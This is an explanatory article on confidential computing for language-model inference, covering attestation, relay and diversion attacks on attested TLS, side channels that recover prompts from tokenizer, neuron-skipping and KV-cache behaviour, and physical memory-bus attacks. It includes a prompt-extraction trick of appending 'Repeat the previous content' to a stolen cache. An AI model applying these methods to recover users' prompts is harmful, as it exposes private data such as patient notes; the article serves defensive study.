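Attestation relies on a unique secret that the manufacturer gives each processor at the factory. On AMD's chips, firmware derives a signing key from this secret and the version numbers of the installed firmware, so a chip with outdated firmware signs with a different key from an updated one. AMD uses an intermediate key to sign a certificate for the signing key, and its root key to certify the intermediate key. A client that has only the root key can therefore check a report from any AMD chip. On Intel's chips, a small TEE called the quoting enclave signs the reports, and its certificates lead back to an Intel root key.

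The next link is the measurement. Before a confidential VM runs its first instruction, AMD's security processor or Intel's TDX module hashes the VM's starting memory. Often this covers little more than the boot firmware. Each stage of the startup then hashes the next one and adds the result to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. A change to any component, or to their order, changes the final value. The model server is usually part of the disk image, so the image's hash covers it. The weights are so large that operators often keep them on a separate disk. The measurement then covers them only if the measured code compares them with a hash stored in the image.

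The signed report contains the measurement, firmware versions, and settings such as whether the host may debug the VM. It also has a 64-byte field that the VM fills in itself. The hardware signs whatever the VM puts there without interpreting it. The VM can use this field to link the report to a client's random number or an encryption key.

A client checks the measurement against accepted hashes, called reference values, which are hard to obtain. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains that a single register can combine several components, so updating any one of them changes the value completely. A hypothetical fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders and four kernels has 24 valid combinations. The software that generates reference values can also be flawed. In August 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed that policies generated by Contrast, its software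 for running containers in confidential VMs, did not catch every substituted image. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists that flaw as critical.

If everything matches, someone can entrust the TEE with a secret. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which a model company encrypts its weights and sends the decryption key only after checking the TEE. The weights can be read only inside the TEE's protected memory. The user separately checks that the TEE runs the approved software before sending a prompt through an encrypted session.

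### Combining the processor's report with the GPU's

Each NVIDIA GPU signs its own report covering its firmware and whether it is in confidential mode, and the processor's report does not describe the GPU. The signatures on the two reports trace back to different manufacturers. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, which evaluated confidential VMs with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, used Intel's verification service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU.

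One way to combine the processor's and GPU's reports is to have the confidential VM check the GPU. The VM's startup code sends the GPU a random number, verifies the signed reply and does not start the model server if the check fails. The client then needs only the processor's report, because its measurement covers the code that checks the GPU. Alternatively, the VM can forward the GPU's report to the client and put a hash of it in the 64-byte field of the processor's report, so that the processor's signature covers both.

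If a client checks only the processor and no code in the VM checks the GPU, the prompt can be exposed when it reaches the GPU. The host supplies the VM's devices and could attach a GPU with confidential mode off, whose memory it can read. If the client checks only the GPU, software in the unchecked VM could copy the prompt. Checking both is still not enough if the two valid reports come from different machines, so the measured code in the VM has to obtain the GPU's report from the GPU it is using.

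### Claims that need more evidence

| Claim a user might infer | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The code has no flaws | Source code review, security testing, prompt updates |
| The service keeps no data | Review of storage, logging and network access, plus proof that the reviewed code is the code running |
| The machine stands in a given place | A trusted record of which chips are where |
| The weights are those advertised | A measured hash of the weights and a trustworthy reference hash |
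| The answer is correct | A check of the answer itself |

A measurement identifies code, but that code may still have flaws. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes an example. When a VM starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain small programs for the Linux kernel to run. A malicious host could use such a program to take control of the VM. The attack did not require changing the kernel, so a matching kernel hash gave no protection.

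Attested code can still store every prompt if its programmers wrote it to do so. Reading the source code can show whether it does, but a reviewer must also check what can change after startup. For example, a Kubernetes administrator who opens a command line inside a running confidential VM does not alter the measurement taken when it started, so the measured image has to disable such access.

If a model's weights are public, anyone can hash the published file and compare the result with the attested hash. They would also detect an operator running a compressed, lower-precision version to save money. If the weights are secret, outsiders can check only that the hash stays the same over time and between users. They depend on the company, or on an auditor with access to the file, to confirm that the hash belongs to the advertised model.

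A model can give a false answer even when correct code runs the right weights. It can also give different answers to the same prompt, so an attestation does not identify one answer as the right one.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

A user who reads the source code still needs to know that the attested program came from it. Compiling the same source twice often produces different files, because compilers and packaging tools may record timestamps and folder names or add files in varying order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source with the specified tools gets an identical file and can calculate the expected measurement. They can compare this with the hash in the report to check that the attested program came from that source, but the check does not assess the source's quality.

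Most users will never compile a model server, and an operator could show auditors a harmless version while running a different one for a targeted user. A public log makes this harder. The operator has to publish the hash of every version in a list that allows additions but no changes or deletions, and the client refuses any measurement missing from the list. The log stores its entries in a tree of hashes, so a client can check that an entry is present without downloading the whole list. With a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

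Logging a harmful version creates a public record but does not stop the version from running. Researchers can use the record to find the problem if they look and if the source or program is available to inspect. The log's operator could also show different lists to different people. Independent observers can detect this by comparing the log's published signed summaries, which should be identical for everyone.

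### Diverted connections

This evidence is useful only if it describes the machine that receives the prompt. TLS, the protocol that secures most websites, is the usual way to protect the connection. In its opening step, the handshake, the client and server create a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The server then sends a certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key. An ordinary certificate links that key to a name, such as a company's web address. Attested TLS adds attestation to the handshake, and some versions send the attestation in place of the ordinary certificate.

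SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The brief combines findings from two papers, one on diversion attacks and the other on relay attacks.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports that attested TLS protocols such as Intel's RA-TLS do not verify the server's identity. This allows diversion, in which an attacker on the network redirects a connection to any other server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. The client still sees a valid report, because the other server does run that code. An attacker who has compromised one such TEE can divert other users' connections to it and read their data. The compromised TEE could be on the attacker's own machine, broken with a physical attack such as the one *DDRop*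 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated on Intel TDX.

To prevent diversion, the client needs to know whose machine it has reached. An ordinary certificate check can establish the provider's name. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also has an organisation endorse its own machines, so that a client can reject a genuine TEE in an attacker's possession. Such an endorsement could also support a claim about location, but the chip does not measure where it is, so the client has to trust the organisation's records. Participants in the standards discussion have also asked how a client would obtain a reliable list of chip identifiers.

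### Relayed attestations and the seven bindings

In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the client and the right server, obtains a genuine report over their own connection to the server, and presents it to the client. The client accepts the report but shares its encryption keys with the attacker, who can read the prompt and pass it on to the server so that the service appears to work normally. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of this danger.

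The defence is to bind the report to the connection. In simplified form, the property needed is that for any report e and session keys x and y,

client accepts (e, x) and server issues (e, y) ⟹ x = y.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven values that a server might put in the 64-byte field during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None of the values guaranteed the property, even at the weakest of the team's three levels, the shared Diffie-Hellman secret. The early exporter in the table is calculated from the client's opening message. The table's list of users comes from the September 2026 draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, except for the entry for Meta's original design, which comes from the team's earlier slides.

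| Value in the report | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's original design |
| Separate random number for attestation | None listed |
| Early exporter | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation number and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation number and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
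| Attestation number, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard |

If the report contains only the client's random number, the attacker can use that number in their own connection to the genuine server and copy the report that comes back. The attacker also needs the server's private key to complete the handshake with the client when the report contains the matching public key. Meta's change of design therefore makes a relay harder, although the researchers still consider the new design vulnerable.

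Meta's Private Processing runs AI functions for WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed it without finding the relay attack. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, notes that the reviewers did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

CVE-2026-33697 is the public catalogue entry for the flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data. It was published in March 2026 with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The entry, as reproduced in OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), rates the attack as complex and as requiring local access. The September draft calls attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because other TEE flaws have lower scores or none. That comparison is weak evidence because the scores also depend on what chip makers agree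 to count as a vulnerability. Some serious physical attacks have no score because the makers don't promise to protect against them.

### How vendors responded, and the proposed repairs

Cocos AI acknowledged the problem in February 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina stress that an attacker must first extract a private key from the TEE. This is a fair limit on the finding, because anyone who can read a TEE's memory may be able to take the prompts directly. But keys can leak in other ways. For instance, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that were not random enough while reporting success, and software might use them to generate keys. The September draft raises this as a possible route but does not report that anyone has broken an attested connection that way.

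Other vendors responded too. Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relay attacks on Contrast in July. The Consortium's project closed its vulnerable code the same month, and the draft standard it followed was withdrawn by its proposers. In September, Privasys, another affected company, changed two of its libraries to perform attestation after the handshake. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argued in Van Lare (2026), *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, that the flaw lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Anjuna has a commercial interest in this view, but the view fits the findings, since a relay uses genuine reports rather than forged ones.

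Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet first proposed adding a value based on the handshake to the message that the server signs. This would tie the report to the keys that encrypt the handshake, but not to the later keys that encrypt the prompt. The September draft urges developers to attest after the handshake instead, when both sides already have those later keys. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for doing so. In April 2026, *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) listed no known attacks on this approach, which is encouraging but does not prove it secure.

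The later check adds an exchange of messages, and the client must hold back its prompt until the check is complete. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar himself favoured attestation during the handshake because it was faster. The newer argument is that long connections need repeated attestation anyway, so a separate mechanism inside the handshake adds complexity for little benefit. The standards group has not settled the matter, and a rival draft still includes attestation during the handshake.

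Cocos AI's version 0.9.0 also attests after the handshake. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, give the new value as

report field = H(K ‖ E),

where K is the server's public key and E is a value that both sides calculate from the session's secrets and the client's random number. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, take another route. Their system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange came from inside the TEE, and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. It works without changes to existing applications or TLS software.

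### A client's checks before it sends a prompt

Suppose a clinic's client software is about to send a patient's notes to a model with public weights. The service runs on an AMD processor with one NVIDIA GPU and attests after the handshake. The client generates a fresh random number, opens a TLS connection and sends the notes only if all of the following checks succeed.

| Check | False assumption it removes |
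|---|---|
| The TLS certificate carries the provider's name | Any server with the right code belongs to the provider |
| The report's signature leads back to AMD's root key | Anything formatted as a report comes from a real chip |
| The report field equals H(K ‖ E) | A genuine report must describe this connection |
| Firmware is up to date and debugging is off | A genuine chip is always securely configured |
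| The measurement matches a reviewed build in the public log | A TEE always runs the published code |
| The measured configuration includes the hash of the published weights | The right software must be running the right model |
| The measured code has verified the GPU | A protected processor implies a protected GPU |
| The provider has endorsed this chip for the promised site | A genuine chip must be in the expected place |

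Suppose an attacker has stolen the server's private key and tries to relay the connection. The certificate is valid and the report comes from a real chip, so the first two checks succeed. But the client's TLS session with the attacker and the attacker's TLS session with the server have different secrets, so the client calculates E₁ while the TEE's report is based on E₂. Since H(K ‖ E₁) differs from H(K ‖ E₂), the client closes the connection before sending the notes.

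The client's code must perform each check correctly. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept AMD reports whose report field was empty or missing, which made the comparison worthless. Its earlier design also replaced the programming language's standard certificate check with a custom routine, so a single bug in that routine could have left the connection unverified.

Users also have to trust whoever supplies the client. If a provider's web page runs these checks in the browser, the provider can send one user a page that skips them and still displays a reassuring message. An independently distributed client with a reproducible build avoids this, because others can inspect the program before it reaches the user.

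## What can the machine's operator infer from memory accesses?

If all of the clinic's checks succeed, the patient's notes reach a genuine confidential VM that runs the published code, and the host cannot read them there. But the host still manages the VM's memory, so it can find out which parts the VM uses and when. Suppose a program keeps one page of memory for each of ten diseases and reads the page for whichever disease a prompt mentions. The host sees only ciphertext, but if it knows the order of the pages and detects that the VM read page seven, it can work out the disease. Parts of the software around a language model look things up in much the same way.

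### How the host observes memory it cannot read

A host sometimes has a legitimate reason to briefly take a page of memory (usually 4,096 bytes) away from a running VM, for example when it moves the VM to another machine. Intel's TDX module therefore lets the host block a page and unblock it later. If the VM touches a blocked page, the processor pauses the VM and gives the host the page's address so that the host can restore the page. A dishonest host can block pages it doesn't intend to move and record the address from each pause, which gives it an ordered list of the pages the VM uses.

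Researchers first used page faults in this way in 2015, against Intel SGX. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) showed that the method also works on TDX. The TDX module controls the translation tables, which stops the host from swapping a VM's pages, but the host can still cause page faults by using the blocking function that the module provides. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the hypervisor keeps the translation table and can withdraw access to a page directly.

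The host can observe memory accesses in finer detail through the processor's cache, which it shares with the VM. The cache keeps recently used data in lines of 64 bytes, so a page contains 64 lines. If the host tries to read the VM's private memory, it gets only zeros, but the time the read takes depends on whether the VM has recently used that line. On one Intel processor, a read took about 350 clock cycles for a line that the VM had not touched and at least 150 more for a line it had just read. Hornetz and colleagues combined the two signals by blocking pages to pause the VM at the right moment and then checking which lines it had used.

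They first tried this on an old implementation of the AES cipher that looks up values in tables, a standard benchmark for side channels. Their best variants recovered the expected information about the first byte of the key in every trial. Cryptography programmers have known about this weakness for years, and OpenSSL turns the table-based version off by default. Programmers of language-model software have had less reason to worry, because most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which normally reads all the weights in the same order whatever the prompt contains. The leaks come from the exceptions, where a program looks something up or skips some of the work.

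### Recovering prompts from the tokenizer

The tokenizer is one such exception. In llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, the tokenizer stores its vocabulary in a hash map. A formula turns each piece of text into a number that selects a short list, and the program reads down the list until it finds the piece. In one example, the list for "Hello" starts with "PAINT" and then "Hello". If the program reads those two entries and stops, the prompt almost certainly contains "Hello".

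The vocabulary of Llama 3.2 has 128,256 entries spread over 2,175 pages, so the page number alone leaves about 59 candidates on average. The cache line usually narrows these to one or two, and the other entries the program read on the way often identify the right one. The tokenizer also looks up many fragments that do not end up as tokens, such as "leas" and "lease" on the way to "Please", but the final tokens still appear in order in one continuous stretch of the record. The researchers used a small commercial language model to find that stretch.

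They tested the method on 500 single-sentence questions, each of which a TDX virtual machine processed once. They scored each recovered text P′ against the original prompt P as

similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|),

where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other and the bars denote length. In a second test, the prompts were 500 invented customer profiles, and an item counted as recovered only if every character was right.

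| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Profiles with Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Even under observation, tokenizing a question took only 62 milliseconds on average with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

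The host must first learn where in physical memory the vocabulary entries are. It sends prompts and watches which memory the VM accesses, so it must be able to use the service as a customer. For Llama 3.2 this took about 4,000 prompts and six hours, although Hornetz and colleagues outline a version that would need only about 120. These locations stay valid until the model server restarts. The host also needs the model's vocabulary, but not its weights. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so keeping the weights secret gives little protection.

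Running the model on a GPU does not help either, because the tokenizer normally stays on the CPU. Moving it to the GPU would cause the 632-fold slowdown that Lee and colleagues measured.

The experiment used a VM with a single virtual processor running a purpose-built test program, while a busy shared server may tokenize several users' prompts at once. The host would then have to separate overlapping records, which the researchers did not attempt. The Hugging Face tokenizer, which vLLM can use, arranges its tables differently each time it starts. Lee and colleagues argue that the host could find the new arrangement with the same kind of test prompts. This is plausible because the arrangement stays fixed while the server runs, but the published attack was on llama.cpp.

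### Neurons that the server skips

Another exception comes from a technique for saving work. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. Neuron i calculates a number aᵢ from the current token and its context, applies a function f, and multiplies the result by its own list of output weights wᵢ. The layer adds these up:

y = Σ f(aᵢ) wᵢ.

Many models use the function f(a) = max(0, a), which turns every negative number into zero. A neuron with f(aᵢ) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the server can skip it and never read wᵢ. In models with this function or a close relative, a neuron is active for between 1.5% and 26% of tokens on average, so the server can avoid most of these reads. But skipping neurons makes the choice of which weights to read depend on the text.

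*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park et al., 2026) describes an attack that uses this against PowerInfer, a model server that skips inactive neurons. PowerInfer ran in a TDX virtual machine with 16 virtual processors. Page-level observation was enough because each neuron's output weights in Llama-2-7b are 4,096 two-byte numbers, which fill two whole pages. The host also needed no prompts of its own, because it supplies the virtual machine's disk and could follow the model's weights from there into memory.

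Each token produces a pattern of active and inactive neurons. Fifteen neurons could in principle distinguish all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768, but neurons overlap in what they respond to, and different tokens can share a pattern. The researchers therefore chose up to 100 first-layer neurons that together best distinguished the tokens. To recover the text, the attacker runs their own copy of the model to rank the likely next tokens given the text so far, then accepts the first one whose pattern matches the observed pattern.

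By watching 100 neurons, the method recovered prompts and answers almost completely across five models and five sets of prompts. It scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share (1 is a perfect match). This slowed inference by 3.7% to 7.2%. Watching every neuron in the first layer would have slowed it by 33% to 114%, which an operator's customers might notice. With fewer neurons, the attacker relies more on guessing from context, which fails for details that the context does little to predict. In the published examples with 15 to 40 neurons, the attacker got a year, a month and a sum of money wrong.

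The attack depends on conditions that most large shared services do not meet:

- **CPU inference.** At least part of the model has to run on the CPU. When the researchers left only the less active half of the neurons there, they could still recover text perfectly from three of the five models, but for the model OPT-6.7b the score fell to 0.03.
- **One user per VM.** The researchers assumed that each user has a separate VM, so they did not have to untangle several users' tokens.
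- **Sparse serving.** The server has to skip inactive neurons. Two of the five models rarely produce exact zeros, and the researchers had to change them so that they ignored the weakest half of their activations.
- **Known base weights.** The attacker needs a copy of the original model. Private fine-tuning with small add-on weights did not prevent recovery, although the attacker had to watch more neurons.

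Batching would probably weaken this signal. If a server read a neuron's weights once for a whole batch, the host would learn only that at least one token needed them. For a neuron active for 10% of tokens, this would happen in 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97% of batches of 32 unrelated tokens, so seeing it would reveal very little. The server would also save very little by skipping inactive neurons, so the technique is better suited to private, lightly used services.

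### Other places where text leaks

The model converts each token into a list of numbers by reading one row of its embedding table. The row number is the token number, so anyone who sees which row the program reads knows the token. The same reads expose the answer, because each generated token goes back into the model. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *I Know What You Said*, using an ordinary program running on the same computer as a local model. When they attacked llama.cpp, about 5% of characters in the recovered answers were wrong, compared with 17% in the recovered prompts. Prompts are harder to recover because the model processes their tokens in parallel, which scrambles the order.

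Gao and colleagues did not attack a TEE. Their program relied on sharing the memory that held the model file, which a confidential VM does not allow, but a malicious host can observe cache lines in other ways. Jo and colleagues take the threat seriously enough to assume that a service in a TEE has already addressed it.

The detokenizer turns the model's output back into text, also by looking up token numbers in a table. In llama.cpp, each table entry takes up 40 bytes. A 64-byte cache line cannot hold two whole entries, and only one entry can straddle the boundary between two neighbouring lines, so each entry touches a different line or pair of lines. A clean observation of which lines are accessed therefore identifies the token. Hornetz and colleagues expect this attack to work against TDX but did not test it.

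Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues carried out such an attack in September 2026 (*Detokenization Leaks*), but on ordinary laptops and desktops. Their program had no special privileges and shared a processor core with the model server. Its signal was much noisier than a host's would be, so they trained a language model to guess the text from it. Another language model judged that 57% to 87% of the guessed general chat answers and 60% to 93% of the medical ones had the same meaning as the full originals. The judging was lenient, accepting a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" as a match for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. In a test on a live AI agent, the attack succeeded on 30% of answer openings, about half the rate in the comparable controlled test.

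The KV cache can also give prompts away, though in a different manner. A server that runs short of GPU memory may move parts of the cache elsewhere. In the confidential VM's private memory they remain protected, but if the server puts them unencrypted in memory that the host can read, the host gets the numbers themselves. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three ways to rebuild the input from them. In the simplest case, a token's key k is its internal representation x multiplied by a weight matrix W. If W is public and has an inverse, then

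x = kW⁻¹,

and x identifies the token. Many newer models produce keys that are shorter than x, so W has no inverse. An attacker can instead compute the cache for one candidate token after another and keep the one that matches. They can also append an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and let the model recite the prompt.

| Source of the leak | Observer | Demonstrated on |
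|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer lookups | Host | llama.cpp in an Intel TDX VM |
| Skipped neurons | Host | PowerInfer in an Intel TDX VM |
| Embedding lookups | Ordinary program on the same computer | Local model servers, no TEE |
| Detokenizer lookups | Ordinary program on the same core | Laptops and desktops, no TEE |
| Contents of the KV cache | Anyone who can read the cache | Caches outside protected memory |

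The KV cache is the easiest of these to protect, because the server can encrypt it before moving it. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of the field, also describes KV-Cloak, a lower-overhead defence proposed alongside the attacks. KV-Cloak scrambles the cache with secret matrices and reportedly reduces the recovered text to noise. Encryption does not help with the first four rows of the table, where the host or program never reads the data.

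### Confidential GPUs and mixture-of-experts models

It is less clear what a host can learn about memory accesses inside a GPU. Lee and colleagues assume it learns nothing, because the GPU's memory and main cache are inside its package. This assumption fits NVIDIA's design, but they did not test it. Control data and transfer times remain visible on the H100, so some information about the GPU's activity still leaks. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during token-by-token generation as one of six open problems for confidential AI.

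Memory accesses may reveal little about a conventional model's input, since the GPU reads all the weights for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of each layer is divided into smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the weights the GPU reads depend on the token. A hypothetical model that uses 8 of 128 experts for each token has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations in each layer, far more than the number of tokens in any vocabulary. The combinations are not equally likely, but they could still carry a great deal of information about the token.

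In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a model to guess text from the experts chosen for each token. It correctly identified 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise to the selections reduced recovery of the text but did not prevent it. They worked from the selections directly and did not show how an attacker would obtain them. *MoEcho* (2025) uses hardware side channels to infer which experts are active, and from that infers the prompts, answers and images that users exchange with a model.

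Whether a host could do the same to a GPU in confidential mode depends partly on where the experts are stored. If the server keeps some of them in the CPU's memory to save space on the GPU, the host could watch the many pages their weights fill, as it did with PowerInfer's neurons. If the experts are spread over several machines, the traffic between the machines may depend on which experts the router selects. If they all stay in the memory of one GPU, the host would need some signal from inside that GPU. Confidential mode disables the performance counters that would be an obvious source, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Batching also makes it harder, because the tokens of many users together will use most of the experts.

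### The vendors' answer and its cost

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues informed Intel and several companies that offer private inference. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), published in April, was the first public reply from a chip maker. Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent this type of attack if developers follow its published advice. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) followed in May. AMD considers all the techniques known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to stop. It recommends using constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data, and, "where appropriate", avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets.

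The companies that write model servers therefore have to solve the problem. They can do so for the tokenizer by making its lookups data-oblivious, which means that the accesses the host can observe do not depend on the text. The crudest way is to read the entire vocabulary for every lookup. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is faster. It keeps moving the stored items around and mixes in decoy reads, so an observer cannot tell which item the program is looking up.

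Hornetz and colleagues tried an existing data structure of this kind and found that each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary hash map. An ordinary lookup takes a small fraction of a microsecond, so the slower one still took only microseconds per token, which is negligible for short prompts. Lee and colleagues measured a similar design in a complete service with a TDX virtual machine and an H100 GPU, using prompts of up to 100,000 words. On average, the first token of the answer took 3.1 times as long to appear. Tokenizing normally accounts for 3–10% of that wait, but it becomes a major part when it takes 19 times as long.

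The paper's own system, OTRO, uses an older scheme called square-root ORAM. The program stores the table in a secret random order and keeps recently used entries in a small separate store, which it scans in full at every lookup. If the wanted entry is already there, the program reads an unused decoy from the table instead. The host therefore never sees the program read the same place in the table twice, and each place looks random. After a fixed number of lookups, the program has to reshuffle the whole table. Tokenizing took 3.6 times as long as normal without reshuffling and 114 times as long with it.

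A tokenizer's tables never change while the server runs, so Lee and colleagues' system, OTRO, can keep 26 to 40 copies, each in a different order, and reshuffle some in the background while another answers lookups. It also cuts long prompts into chunks, so that the CPU tokenizes one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one. With 2,000-word prompts, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long to produce the first token as they did without protection, but the total wait was still only about 260 milliseconds. At 100,000 words, OTRO was 2–4% faster than the unprotected service because it overlaps CPU and GPU work, which an unprotected server could also do.

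The fourth model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, did worse. Its first token took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long, even for long prompts, because the GPU processed the prompts faster than the CPU could reshuffle the tables. In a test with many requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of requests OTRO handled per second was within 2% of the unprotected server's. The extra copies of the tokenizer's tables take up 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of memory, which is manageable on a server with a data-centre GPU.

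OTRO still reveals the length of the prompt. Lee and colleagues estimated how much this matters by considering an attacker who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 real ones, and so starts with log₂ 20,000 = 14.3 bits of uncertainty. The exact length in bytes removes 8.8 bits, leaving the equivalent of about 47 equally likely prompts. The exact number of lookups would narrow this to about three, so OTRO rounds that number up with dummy lookups, which makes it almost useless to the attacker. Real attackers rarely have such a list, but the calculation shows that length should be protected too. OTRO also doesn't hide some finer signals, such as the timing of individual instructions.

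### Savings that are hard to hide

The tokenizer's memory accesses are relatively easy to hide because its tables are small and it does the same kind of work for every prompt. Caching and skipping neurons save time by doing less work for some inputs than for others, so hiding the difference tends to cancel the savings. Lee and colleagues turned off the Hugging Face tokenizer's cache of recently split words for this reason, since whether a word is in the cache depends on earlier text and the host can see the difference. Similarly, a model server that uses prefix caching could hide the time it saves only by waiting for just as long. Other users can sometimes measure this saving too.

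Skipped neurons show how quickly the cost of ORAM grows. The output weights that the server might skip in OPT-6.7b come to

32 layers × 16,384 neurons × 8,192 bytes ≈ 4.3 gigabytes,

so even OTRO's smallest pool of 26 copies would need about 112 gigabytes. A tree-based ORAM needs only one copy but has to read at least 14 blocks of data for each block it wants in a table of this size. If 10% of the neurons were active, it would read 1.4 times as much data as a server that skipped nothing. The balance is better for models in which only 1% or 2% of neurons are active, but the number of active neurons would still vary with the text. The simplest defence is to stop skipping neurons, which gives up a speed-up of as much as a factor of two. For mixture-of-experts models, the equivalent would be to run every expert for every token. In the example with 8 of 128 experts, that would mean 16 times as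 much work, which no commercial service would accept.

Hardware changes could protect all of these programs without rewriting them. Hornetz and colleagues suggest letting a VM prevent the host from blocking its pages, since many VMs never need to move to another machine while running. They also propose that the cache treat the host's and the VM's copies of an address as separate entries, so that the host's timing no longer depends on what the VM has read. No one has tried either idea on real processors. In the meantime, a VM could monitor its own page faults and cache misses for signs of observation, although an attack that slows inference by only a few percent might go unnoticed. None of these measures would hide the addresses from someone who attaches equipment to the wires between the processor and its memory.

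## What happens when an attacker has physical access to the server?

A processor exchanges data with its memory modules over a bus, a set of parallel wires on the motherboard. An attacker who can open the server can fit a device called an interposer between a module and its socket to record or alter the traffic. Addresses cross the bus unencrypted, and *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used them to work out a program's memory accesses. The processor encrypts the data, but three attacks published in autumn 2025 got around this encryption with cheap equipment.

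### Repeated ciphertext

Intel's and AMD's current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. In simplified form, the processor turns a value P at address A into the ciphertext

C = E(K, A, P),

where K is the encryption key. The same value looks different at another address or under another key, but at one address and under one key it always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes "yes", "no" and "yes" to one address in turn:

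| Write | Value | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a fresh counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 7C41 | 93D0 |
| 2 | no | B20E | 1F6A |
| 3 | yes | 7C41 | C857 |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can see when two encrypted values match. If they can get the program to write a known value, perhaps by sending it a request of their own, they also learn which ciphertext represents that value. Over time they can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. According to Intel (2026), each 16-byte block of memory has its own dictionary.

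An attacker who can alter the traffic can do more. After the second write, they can put 7C41 back, and the program will read "yes" where it should read "no". A counter n that changes with every write stops the observer from matching values. The processor can detect the replay too if it stores an integrity tag, a keyed hash of the address, counter and ciphertext:

T = MAC(K, A, n, C).

After the second write, the processor expects a tag for n = 2, but the old data carries a tag for n = 1.

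NVIDIA protects the link between processor and GPU with a counter and a tag. Nertney and Mandakolathur call it "unacceptable" for repeated messages on that link to look the same. The counter adds little overhead because messages arrive in order and each side only has to keep count. To protect memory the same way, the processor would need a separate counter for every 64-byte line, because a program can read any part of memory at any time. If each counter were 8 bytes, the counters would take up an eighth as much space as the data. Counters for a large memory would not fit on the processor chip, so they would have to be stored in memory too. The processor would then need to protect them from replay and fetch them along with the data.

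Intel's older SGX for PCs varied its encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) explains that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes, too little for most language models, to one terabyte.

### Three attacks from autumn 2025

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
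| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Limited access to the motherboard | Physical access to the server | Physical access and a modified operating system |
| What the device does | Redirects addresses | Records ciphertext | Records ciphertext |
| Result | Access to protected memory, replay of old data | Theft of an SGX attestation key | Theft of an Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and of keys inside an AMD confidential VM |

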